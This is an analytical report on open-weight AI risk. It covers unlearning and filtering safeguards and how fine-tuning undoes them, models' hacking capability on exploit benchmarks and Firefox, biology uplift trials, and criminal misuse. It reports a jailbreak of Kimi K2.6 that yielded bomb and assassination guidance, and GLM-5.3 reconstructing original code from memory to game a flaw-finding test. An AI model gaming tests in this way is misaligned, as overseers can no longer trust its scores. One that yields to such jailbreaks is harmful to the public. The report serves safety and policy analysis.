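Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. One common method, RMU, trains the model to produce random patterns in its internal numbers when it processes text on the unwanted subject, and nearly the same patterns as before when it processes other text. Another, circuit breaking, pushes the patterns for unwanted text away from the original ones. Both take far less computation than training a new model on filtered data.

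Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking suppressed the unwanted biology knowledge about as well as filtering did. It also made models worse at using facts supplied in the prompt, which filtering can't do, but it quickly stopped working when models were fine-tuned, even on unrelated text. O'Brien and colleagues got the best overall results by combining the two methods, though none of the defences they tested held up against both fine-tuning and facts supplied in the prompt.

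Some developers try to make a model resist retraining. During training, they simulate an attacker who retrains the model, then adjust the weights so that the attack achieves less. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers have mostly trained models against only a few kinds of attack. A model that resists those may still be vulnerable to others.

| Safeguard | Retraining it withstood | Who ran the test |
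|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training and unlearning | Dozens of steps | Independent researchers |
| The best tamper-resistant methods | Several hundred steps | Independent researchers |
| Filtered training data | Up to 10,000 steps | O'Brien and colleagues, on their own models |

Steps differ in size between studies, so the comparison is rough. The last column matters more, because developers of safeguards often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, yet outsiders have broken the same kinds of methods much sooner. Filtering could also turn out to be less resistant than its result suggests once other teams try hard to defeat it. Methods that survive longer tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency.

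Gradient routing directs training updates from dangerous text mainly to one part of a network, which the developer can delete before publishing the rest. This avoids having to remove knowledge that is spread throughout the model. In principle, it can work better than filtering when some dangerous documents go undetected, because the model may learn to send similar material to the same part. It resembles the separable models that Amodei mentioned as promising.

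### Newer tests and larger models

Two studies from 2026 looked at whether these safeguards get stronger as models grow. Both used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities, because the models were too small to have any worth measuring.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. An article on growing vegetables that mentions salmonella might lose only the words about disease. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was 1/30. The effect of both methods grew with model size.

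To relearn the removed material, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much retraining as a model treated with RMU, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. Larger models also needed less retraining relative to the compute used in their original training.

Rathi and Radford found that a token-filtered model didn't need to understand a subject well to recognise and refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, it refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more other requests. It probably only had to tell unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones. The document-filtered model did much worse and refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

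Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with a form of unlearning during pretraining. Ordinary training reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Their program did this on filtered text, but after every 50 steps it took one step on medical text in the opposite direction. In simplified form, that step is

*θ* ← *θ* + *c* *η* ∇*L*,

where *θ* stands for the weights, *L* is the loss on medical text, ∇*L* is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, *η* is the usual size of a step, and *c* makes this one three to five times larger. The model therefore gets repeatedly worse at medicine while it learns everything else.

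They then retrained each model on medical papers until it predicted that kind of text as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how much text this took.

| Safeguard | Model with 113 million weights | Model with 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
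| Document filtering with repeated suppression | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the larger model about 20 times as hard to retrain as document filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. But retraining still succeeded against every method. Even 2.09 million tokens, very roughly a few hundred papers, is only 0.01% as much text as the model's original training used.

These figures seem to conflict with the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood, probably mainly because the tests measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their style, while O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts. On medical questions, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model still did worse than the document-filtered one after roughly eight times as much retraining, although by then the token-filtered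 model did about as badly as the suppressed one. Measuring only how well a model predicts text would underestimate how long its gaps in knowledge last.

Kimi K3 has about 2,700 times as many weights as the largest model in this study and 400 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues' models. The advantage of suppression may keep growing at that scale. But larger models tend to learn more from each example, so they might learn more from the few dangerous documents that slip through a filter, and retraining them might take less text.

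### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific findings. A model can't work out the result of a laboratory experiment from general text, so a filter that removes every account of the experiment also keeps the result out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for this kind of knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of documents.

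They don't expect filtering training data to work as well for tendencies such as abusive language. Earlier studies found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour, perhaps because they had seen too little such text to recognise it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

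Hacking requires some specialised facts, but much of it is ordinary programming. To find a security flaw, a model has to read code, work out what it does with unexpected input and test the guess, much as a programmer does when fixing a bug. A developer could remove every article about attacks from the training data and still produce a model that is good at finding flaws. Removing the programming text too would ruin one of the model's most valuable uses. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

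Defenders also need much of the material a filter would remove. They take malicious programs apart to see how they work, and they attack their own networks to find weaknesses before criminals do.

Medical knowledge can't be perfectly separated from biology. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, suppressing medicine raised the loss by 4.09 on medical questions, 0.59 on biology questions and 0.16 on general questions. Filtering too narrowly can also fail. Casper and colleagues cite research in which removing niche scientific topics didn't produce lasting safeguards, and OpenAI's filtering of the training data for gpt-oss had no clear effect.

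### Models released with less hacking ability

In autumn 2026, Chinese developers tried filtering hacking material out of the training data for models far larger than those in the academic experiments. Moonshot filtered both the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general programming.

K3.1 Pro failed 19% of Moonshot's own hacking test, twice the share for a similar version without the filtering. The filtering reduced the model's hacking ability, but it is still very capable. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that it still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid publishing weights that advance the frontier of hacking ability.

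Tencent released its open-weight model Hy4 on 4 November. The company said it had limited the security material in the training data to "defensive" content, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. It filtered out material on developing exploits, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates) and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). Defenders use reverse engineering and penetration testing every day, so the model may also lack some useful skills.

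Alibaba disclosed less about its methods. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot all have weaker offensive abilities and better defensive ones. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. This protects the model's safeguards much better than filtering does, but it removes the benefits of open weights.

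These releases followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools for certain kinds of attack, so the companies had legal as well as safety reasons to act. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI security company Fangcun AI, called removing offensive material from training a good balance between cost and effectiveness, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). He may be right about the models as released. Moonshot's results don't show how much retraining would restore the missing ability, and the reported details about Hy4 and Qwen include no comparison like Moonshot's.

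### What result would show that a safeguard holds

A convincing test would need two versions of a large model that differ only in the safeguard. An outside team would get the weights of the protected version and try, by any method, to make it as capable as the unprotected one. The team should also be able to give the model documents and a search tool, since real users can. Whole tasks would measure capability better than multiple-choice questions, because a model can sometimes guess the answers.

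The team testing the safeguard should report how much money, expert time and training material it used. If it restored the model's full ability in a week with a few thousand dollars and material from a public library, the developer should assume that users will have that ability and decide whether to publish on that basis. If a well-funded team with experts in the field failed after months, the safeguard would probably stop most people, though perhaps not a government.

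The value of a safeguard also depends on what else people can download. As long as GLM-5.2 is available, filtering a similarly capable model does little to stop someone who wants help with hacking. Filtering matters most for a model that, without it, would be the most capable one available for download.

Even a good result would be provisional, because a safeguard that withstands one attack can fail against another, and nobody can test every attack. Nobody can recall published weights either, so developers should want a wide safety margin before relying on a safeguard. They should also repeat the test on each new model, because results from small models may not carry over to larger ones.

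Such tests are rare. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by retraining it for harm. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety test results of any kind for only 3.6% of them, according to Actualno.

Moonshot already has what it needs for a first test on hacking, because it trained a similar version of K3.1 Pro without the filtering. An outside team could try to raise the published model's score from 81.0% to 90.5% and report the resources this took, without publishing its methods or the retrained weights.

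## How much dangerous capability a published model adds

A single release can now greatly increase the hacking ability available for download. Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3* that this model, launched in August 2026, more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of turning software flaws into working attacks. The evidence on biology is much more limited. AI models from mid-2025 didn't clearly help novices in a laboratory trial, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit, and people can now download stronger models.

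How much dangerous capability a model seems to add also depends on which models it is compared with. GLM-5.3 far surpassed earlier open-weight models, but on one test it did no better than a closed model that Anthropic already had in April.

### Three baselines

Someone judging a release can compare the new model with the open-weight models people already have, with closed models as their providers offer them, or with no AI model at all.

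GLM-5.3 was much better at exploiting software flaws than earlier open-weight models. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, and it didn't produce a complete exploit for any of them (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder notes that GLM-5.2 hadn't either. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts when Anthropic ran the benchmark on it.

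Anthropic competes with cheap open-weight models, and its set-up may have differed from the institutes'. But Z.ai's own figures are consistent with Anthropic's. ExploitBench also has a score that gives credit for partial progress, and My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that this score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3.

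Comparison with a closed model makes the added capability look smaller. In Anthropic's test, its own Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts, and a difference of six could easily be chance. However, Anthropic restricts access to Mythos because it fears misuse, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, so an ordinary criminal can't use it. The marginal risk therefore depends on how much help criminals can get from closed models despite the safeguards. They can surely get some, but less than the models' full ability, and there is little public evidence of how much.

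Compared with having no AI model at all, a published model adds even more dangerous capability, at least for people who can't hack. This comparison is useful for deciding how much to spend on defence against AI in general, but not for deciding whether a developer should publish one more model.

The best baseline for a release decision is probably whatever each group of attackers could already use. For most amateurs, that is an older open-weight model or a closed one they can jailbreak, while a state agency may have a private model. The overall verdict therefore depends on which attackers someone worries about, and each side of the dispute can choose a baseline that suits it without saying anything false. For example, a company that publishes weights can point to a stronger closed model, while a company that sells closed models can point to its safeguards.

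### How small steps add up

Suppose regulators let developers publish any model that scores no more than ten points above the best open-weight model on ExploitBench. Kimi K3, at 32%, would pass because it was about eight points above GLM-5.2, which scored 24.4%. GLM-5.3 would fail because it was 22 points above K3. But the rule would also allow three successive releases, each ten points above the last, which would raise the top score from 24.4% to 54.4%. Three different companies could publish these models without any of them doing anything unusual.

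Equal increases in a test score also don't necessarily mean equal increases in harm. K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 but completed no exploits, so the difference may have mattered little to attackers. A model that sometimes completes an exploit is much more useful to them.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) advises developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because small increases in risk can add up.

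An absolute limit has the opposite weakness, because it does little good once one downloadable model has passed it. Developers are also most likely to be unsure about the first model to pass it. A regulator could catch a series of small increases in capability by comparing each new model with the best open-weight model of a year earlier, as well as with the latest, though the older comparison would also count abilities that downloadable models already have.

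### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers measure the capability lag by finding a closed model that scored about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the time between their releases. For example, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 at its release in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 in November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind.

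The lag of a single model is only approximate. The margin of error for K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that range is below the score of GPT-5, which was eight months old when K2.6 was released, and the top is above that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after K2.6. Averages over several models are more reliable. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

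A lag in months can also hide how large the difference in ability is. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on how long a task models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It puts the lag at 4.4 months and the doubling time for closed models at 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. If closed models started doubling every three months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 2.8. Open-weight models would be just as close in time but much further behind in ability.

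Mozilla supports open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's. The newest estimate is shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind earlier frontier scores and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

| What researchers measured | Open-weight models | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, average since January 2026 | The best at each date | 4 months | Epoch AI |
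| General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Frontier scores, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| Length of tasks | Open models as a group | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, US government estimate | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months | The Straits Times |
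| Length of hacking tasks | Open models as a group | 5.7 months | The Decoder |

These figures are inconsistent on whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general capability. Epoch's hacking lag is longer than its general lag, while CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind in general capability and four in hacking. Even for a single model, GLM-5.3, estimates of the hacking lag differ by two or three months.

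Some of the variation comes from task length. The 70 short tasks from the UK's AISI each test one skill. A data analyst might manage the easiest 18, while the hardest eight usually take a decade of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as closed models released four months earlier. It lagged closed models by nearly seven months in simulated attacks on whole networks, where a model has to plan and recover from mistakes over many steps. AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it used fewer of these simulations. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

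A model's measured capability also depends on how much computing it is allowed to use. Lyptus Research, which produced the 5.7-month estimate from 291 tasks, found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle 3.1-hour hacking tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. A tester who sets a low token limit for every model may therefore miss differences that appear only at a higher limit.

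How far behind open-weight models appear seems to depend most on whether developers could have seen the test questions. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks put open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, and open-weight developers may do more of this. A smaller part of the gap may not be real, because people running private tests often use outside hosts, and some hosts run open-weight models with faults that lower their scores. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in November so that companies can't train on most of the questions.

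The security company Irregular found a related problem when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which helped it notice what had changed. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so the problem casts doubt on the scores of both open and closed models.

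AISI argues that organisations with access to the best closed models can use the lag between closed and open-weight models to find and fix their own weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. The institute measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the time to prepare may be getting shorter. Defenders without access to the best closed models benefit much less from the lag.

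### Kimi K3 against a simulated company

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 included a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and the UK institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model got ten attempts.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Complete exploits | Average step reached, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
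| GLM-5.2 | 24% | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 |
| Best US models | Not given here | 20 of 41 on average | 28.5 |

K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models had finished it six or seven times. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone first gives it access to the network. Real networks are usually harder to attack than the simulation, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and which its designers had built with a route to the end.

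A success rate of one in ten gives little protection where attempts are cheap and nobody is watching. Ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A full run of this attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro in AISI's earlier test. On tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. However, V4-Pro was clearly weaker at the long attack, and on a live network each failed attempt might alert the defenders.

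The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards for the test, so their results compare what the models can do and don't show what a member of the public could get a closed model to do. By that comparison, K3 added a moderate amount to the capabilities people could already download and nothing to what AI could already do. The increase in downloadable capabilities matters more when considering a criminal whom closed providers would block.

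K3's results were also a poor guide to the next release. GLM-5.3 came out within weeks and completed exploits on the benchmark where K3 had completed none. It was still weak at longer operations. In Irregular's tests, it finished three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

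Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous others could make it. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking and tested the result. Other developers had mostly reported only how often their unmodified models refused harmful requests.

The assumed attacker is skilled, has at least a million dollars to spend on computing, and can collect specialist training material, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Few criminals fit that description, but one group that did could share the resulting model.

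The retrained gpt-oss model refused almost nothing. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat the company's closed o3 model by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web search. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" danger level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Retraining hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking ability, and neither it nor o3 completed any simulated network attack without hints.

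Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities of downloadable models but would not substantially advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model's weights.

The comparison was probably unfair to gpt-oss, because the researchers didn't retrain the rival open-weight models. Those models may have been more dangerous at worst than their scores suggested, in which case gpt-oss would add less to what was already available. Other weaknesses in the study could have made gpt-oss look too safe. The training sets were fairly small, and the researchers didn't put back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the biology tests also used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work.

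The hacking results are now badly out of date, since Kimi K3 has completed a simulated attack much longer than any a retrained gpt-oss could manage. The study's explanation for the small gains from retraining also needs revising. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. It had already been trained extensively for this kind of work, so they weren't surprised that more training had little effect. But GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains over GLM-5.2 came from further training. Few attackers could match Z.ai's staff and computing power, so this doesn't prove that outsiders could do the same, but it does mean that a developer can't assume retraining will add little.

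o3 is also out of date as a comparison model, since Kimi K2.5 matched it on Epoch's general index in January 2026. A developer using the same method today would need to compare against a newer closed model and include GLM-5.3 among the existing open-weight models.

### Firefox fixes turned into attacks

When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, the corrected code becomes public before every user has the update. A skilled attacker can study the change, identify the flaw and attack people still running the old version. Anthropic writes that this work used to require scarce expertise.

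In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of whether GLM-5.3 could develop working attacks on Firefox. The model succeeded against all six releases it tried, dated 17 September to 26 October, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian account of the test, reports that each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop and let a web page read files on the visitor's computer.

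The six successes out of six are less general than they sound, because each attack also relied on the same undisclosed flaw, which the model found again every time. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after Epoch reported it, so one repair may have stopped all six attacks. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* adds that they worked in a prepared environment, so the result doesn't mean that any user could repeat it.

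Epoch's test is still some of the strongest evidence that a downloadable model can do damaging work on software that millions of people use. It shows less about how much capability GLM-5.3 added. Mythos Preview had already built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes, and Anthropic found that its public models could also build some with their safeguards off. AI models already had this ability, but people could now get it without Anthropic's permission. Measuring how much GLM-5.3 added over earlier downloadable models would require an older open-weight model's result on the same six releases, which the accounts of Epoch's test don't give.

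Smaller models may add nearly as much dangerous capability as larger ones. Kumari reports that Anthropic had GLM-5.3 Flash build an attack from two known flaws, one in Chrome, for $20.40 in model fees and 20 minutes of a person's attention. Flash can run on hardware that costs less than many cars. But this was a single demonstration by expert researchers, and known flaws can't be used against people who have installed the updates.

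### Biology tests and human uplift

A model used for hacking can do most of its work on a computer, so testing the model alone is reasonably informative. Such a test is less informative in biology, because a person has to carry out the work in a laboratory, and someone who gets excellent answers from a model may still be unable to keep cells alive.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone while attempting a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the set, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

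This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no help at all. Hong and colleagues estimated afterwards that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. To reliably detect a doubling of the success rate from 6% to 12%, a trial would need about 350 people in each group.

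A second trial, which involved no laboratory work, gave a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities. Together the two trials suggest that AI already helps novices a lot with knowledge and planning, but that a lack of practical skill still holds them back. Better models might help with that too, for instance by explaining what went wrong in an experiment from a photograph of it, though the trials can't show how soon.

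Neither trial measured the marginal risk from open-weight models, because neither compared a new download with an older one. In January 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 matched leading closed models from June 2025 on Epoch's general capability index. If open models lag by a similar amount in biology, a rough guess is that Hong and colleagues' result applies to the best open-weight models of early 2026, which are now several releases old.

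The trials also didn't test retraining, and a group could retrain an open-weight model on the exact procedure it cared about. But the volunteers had a laboratory, materials and a set of tasks, which a real attacker would have to arrange. Trials on novices don't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who are far fewer but don't face the practical obstacles that stopped nearly everyone in the laboratory.

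### What would settle the question

Before a model is released, an outside team could measure how much hacking capability it would add. The team would retrain the new model and the best existing open-weight model with the same budget, then test both on the same private tasks. It would also record what ordinary account holders could get from closed models with all safeguards on. If the new model did no better than the stronger of those two baselines, withholding it would achieve little. If it completed attacks that neither baseline could, releasing it would add real danger, regardless of what the laboratories' most restricted models can do.

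This would take weeks and perhaps a few million dollars if the team matched the attacker OpenAI imagined. Moonshot or Z.ai could afford that, but a university might not be able to. A cheaper test with less retraining would still detect large jumps such as the one from K3 to GLM-5.3, though it could miss an ability that appears only after more training.

Biology tests are slower because they need human participants. A trial with four groups (the internet alone, a closed model with safeguards, an older open-weight model and the new one) would need about 1,400 novices to detect a doubling, from 6% to 12%, in the share who complete every step. By the time it finished, developers would probably have released several better models. Researchers could use fewer people by counting how many steps each person completes. They could also run the trial on closed models first, since these reach a given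 level of capability months before open-weight ones. If the trial took less time than that lag, a clear result would arrive while developers could still decide what to publish.

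## What attackers and defenders have done with open-weight models

Offenders have used modified open-weight image models to make sexual images of children, and of women without their consent, on a large scale. This is by far the best-documented harm from published weights. Much less crime involving open-weight language models has been documented, and most known criminal use of AI has involved closed models. Criminals may prefer closed models, or they may use both kinds while only the providers of closed models can detect it. Defenders have one well-described success, Hugging Face's investigation of its July 2026 break-in, and few others that have been measured.

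### Sexual imagery made with open image models

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, identified 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) puts the 2025 total at just over 4,500, so the monthly rate nearly tripled. Most images showed girls, and most showed children aged seven to 13. Some showed children under two, according to the IWF's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*.

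The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Analysts put 65% of them in the most severe category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. AI imagery is still a small share of everything the charity handles. Its totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, and exclude most of what offenders keep offline or share over encrypted networks.

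These totals don't separate open models from closed ones. The evidence about open models comes from analysts who monitor offenders' forums, where models that run locally are the "tool of choice" because nobody moderates them. Some forums ban members who try to make abuse imagery with cloud services, for fear that a company's records could identify them. On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 modified models, including some that imitated known victims.

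Adults are targets too. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and found almost 35,000 public variants built to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 variants they examined more closely, 96% depicted women. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

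Most of the variants were LoRA adapters, which people can train on a home computer in about 15 minutes. The descriptions of many variants suggested they were meant for sexual images, but not all were. The researchers didn't generate any images themselves, and download counts don't show how many images each user made.

Withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model, has achieved little. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child abuse imagery. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that the model was eventually pulled but still circulates widely. Hawkins and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face alone at more than three million a month.

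### How far image models are a guide to language models

Language models spread in the same way. CBS News searched Hugging Face for a term used for models with their refusals removed and found more than 8,000. That count shows how many such models are available but doesn't measure criminal use, because novelists and security researchers download them as well as criminals.

LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that Tech Against Terrorism found a self-described National Socialist selling a chatbot built on a modified open-weight model. The price was $14.88, a number neo-Nazis use as a symbol. The chatbot answered questions about explosives and toxins. LBC doesn't link it to any attack or say how many people paid for it.

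An abusive image does harm as soon as someone makes and shares it, whereas text usually does harm only after a further step. A scam message has to fool its reader, malicious code has to get past a network's defences, and instructions for a weapon are useless without materials and skill. Image models also run on ordinary graphics cards, while the most capable language models don't.

Offenders have a stronger reason to leave closed services when they want images than when they want text. Filters on closed image generators often block sexual pictures of real people, so people who want them have to go elsewhere. A fraudster who wants a polite email that appears to come from a bank can usually get one from a closed chatbot, because the request looks innocent. The history of image models is therefore a good guide to what happens when closed services refuse something that many people want, though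 it is a poor guide to how much damage a language model does.

### Open-weight language models in crime and hacking

The clearest case of hacking with an identified open-weight language model comes from Ukraine. In July 2025 the country's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, investigated emails to government authorities that carried a program called LAMEHUG. The emails came from compromised accounts and impersonated ministry officials. According to The Hacker News (2025), the program sent requests to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through Hugging Face's hosted service, and the model wrote commands for the victim's computer.

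CERT-UA linked the emails to APT28, a hacking group, with "moderate" confidence, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*. Google, which calls the same program PROMPTSTEAL, also attributes it to APT28 and describes the group as backed by the Russian government. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, lists it as the first known malware to query language models as part of an attack. These accounts describe the targets and what the program was built to do, but not how much the hackers stole.

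The model probably added little. Some of the commands only gathered information about the computer. Any competent hacker could write those in advance, and a closed model would probably write them too. Generating new commands each time may make malware harder for security software to recognise, but that doesn't require an open-weight model either.

The hackers sent their requests to a hosting company, which could have logged or blocked them, and so did not use the main freedom that downloadable weights give, which is to run the model privately. Using a host also meant that the malware had to specify which model to use, which let investigators identify it. A gang that wrote its malware beforehand with a private copy of Qwen would have left no such clue.

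Beyond this case, the public record is sparse. In December 2025, Transformer reported few known concrete examples of serious harm from DeepSeek's models, though it mentioned reports of some cyberattacks. That evidence covers only one model publisher and predates the release of much stronger models.

Research demonstrations are more common than recorded crimes, and people sometimes confuse the two. Two experiments show what a criminal could do, though neither had a victim. In one, the security company Mindgard spent a week getting Kimi K2.6 to drop its restrictions. According to CBS News, the model gave instructions for making bombs and offered a plan for assassinating a world leader. The other experiment was Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox.

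### Why most recorded cases involve closed models

*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, concluded that most documented criminal activity so far had used closed models. For example, a scam network in Cambodia used ChatGPT to commit romance and investment fraud and to impersonate the police. OpenAI reported in July that it had disrupted the network.

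Criminals have good reasons to prefer closed models. The best ones are more capable, and a subscription costs little, whereas RUSI estimates that renting enough hardware to run Kimi K3 costs £31,000 to £34,000 a month. Even sellers of criminal tools seem to choose closed models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that Google found several services relying on jailbroken commercial models, including Xanthorox, a toolkit advertised as private and self-hosted.

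This preference might not last. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype* argues that cybercriminals usually innovate because an old source of income has closed, and less often because a new technology has appeared. If so, better enforcement by providers of closed models could push criminals towards downloadable ones.

The record is also skewed toward the models of the companies that write it. OpenAI reports on ChatGPT, and Anthropic bases its analysis of misuse on activity in Claude and its other products. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on more sources, because Google's consultants also investigate break-ins at other companies, but it also relies partly on activity Google sees in Gemini. No company has a comparable view of models on private machines.

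A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *s* be the true share of criminal use that involves closed models. If investigators detect and identify a fraction *c* of that use, and a fraction *o* of the use of open-weight models, the share of recorded cases that involve closed models is

*sc* / (*sc* + (1 − *s*)*o*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals use open and closed models equally often, and that investigators catch 20% of the closed use but only 1% of the open use. Closed models would make up 95% of recorded cases, and would still make up 69% if they accounted for only a tenth of the real use. RUSI's finding is therefore compatible with almost any true balance between open and closed use.

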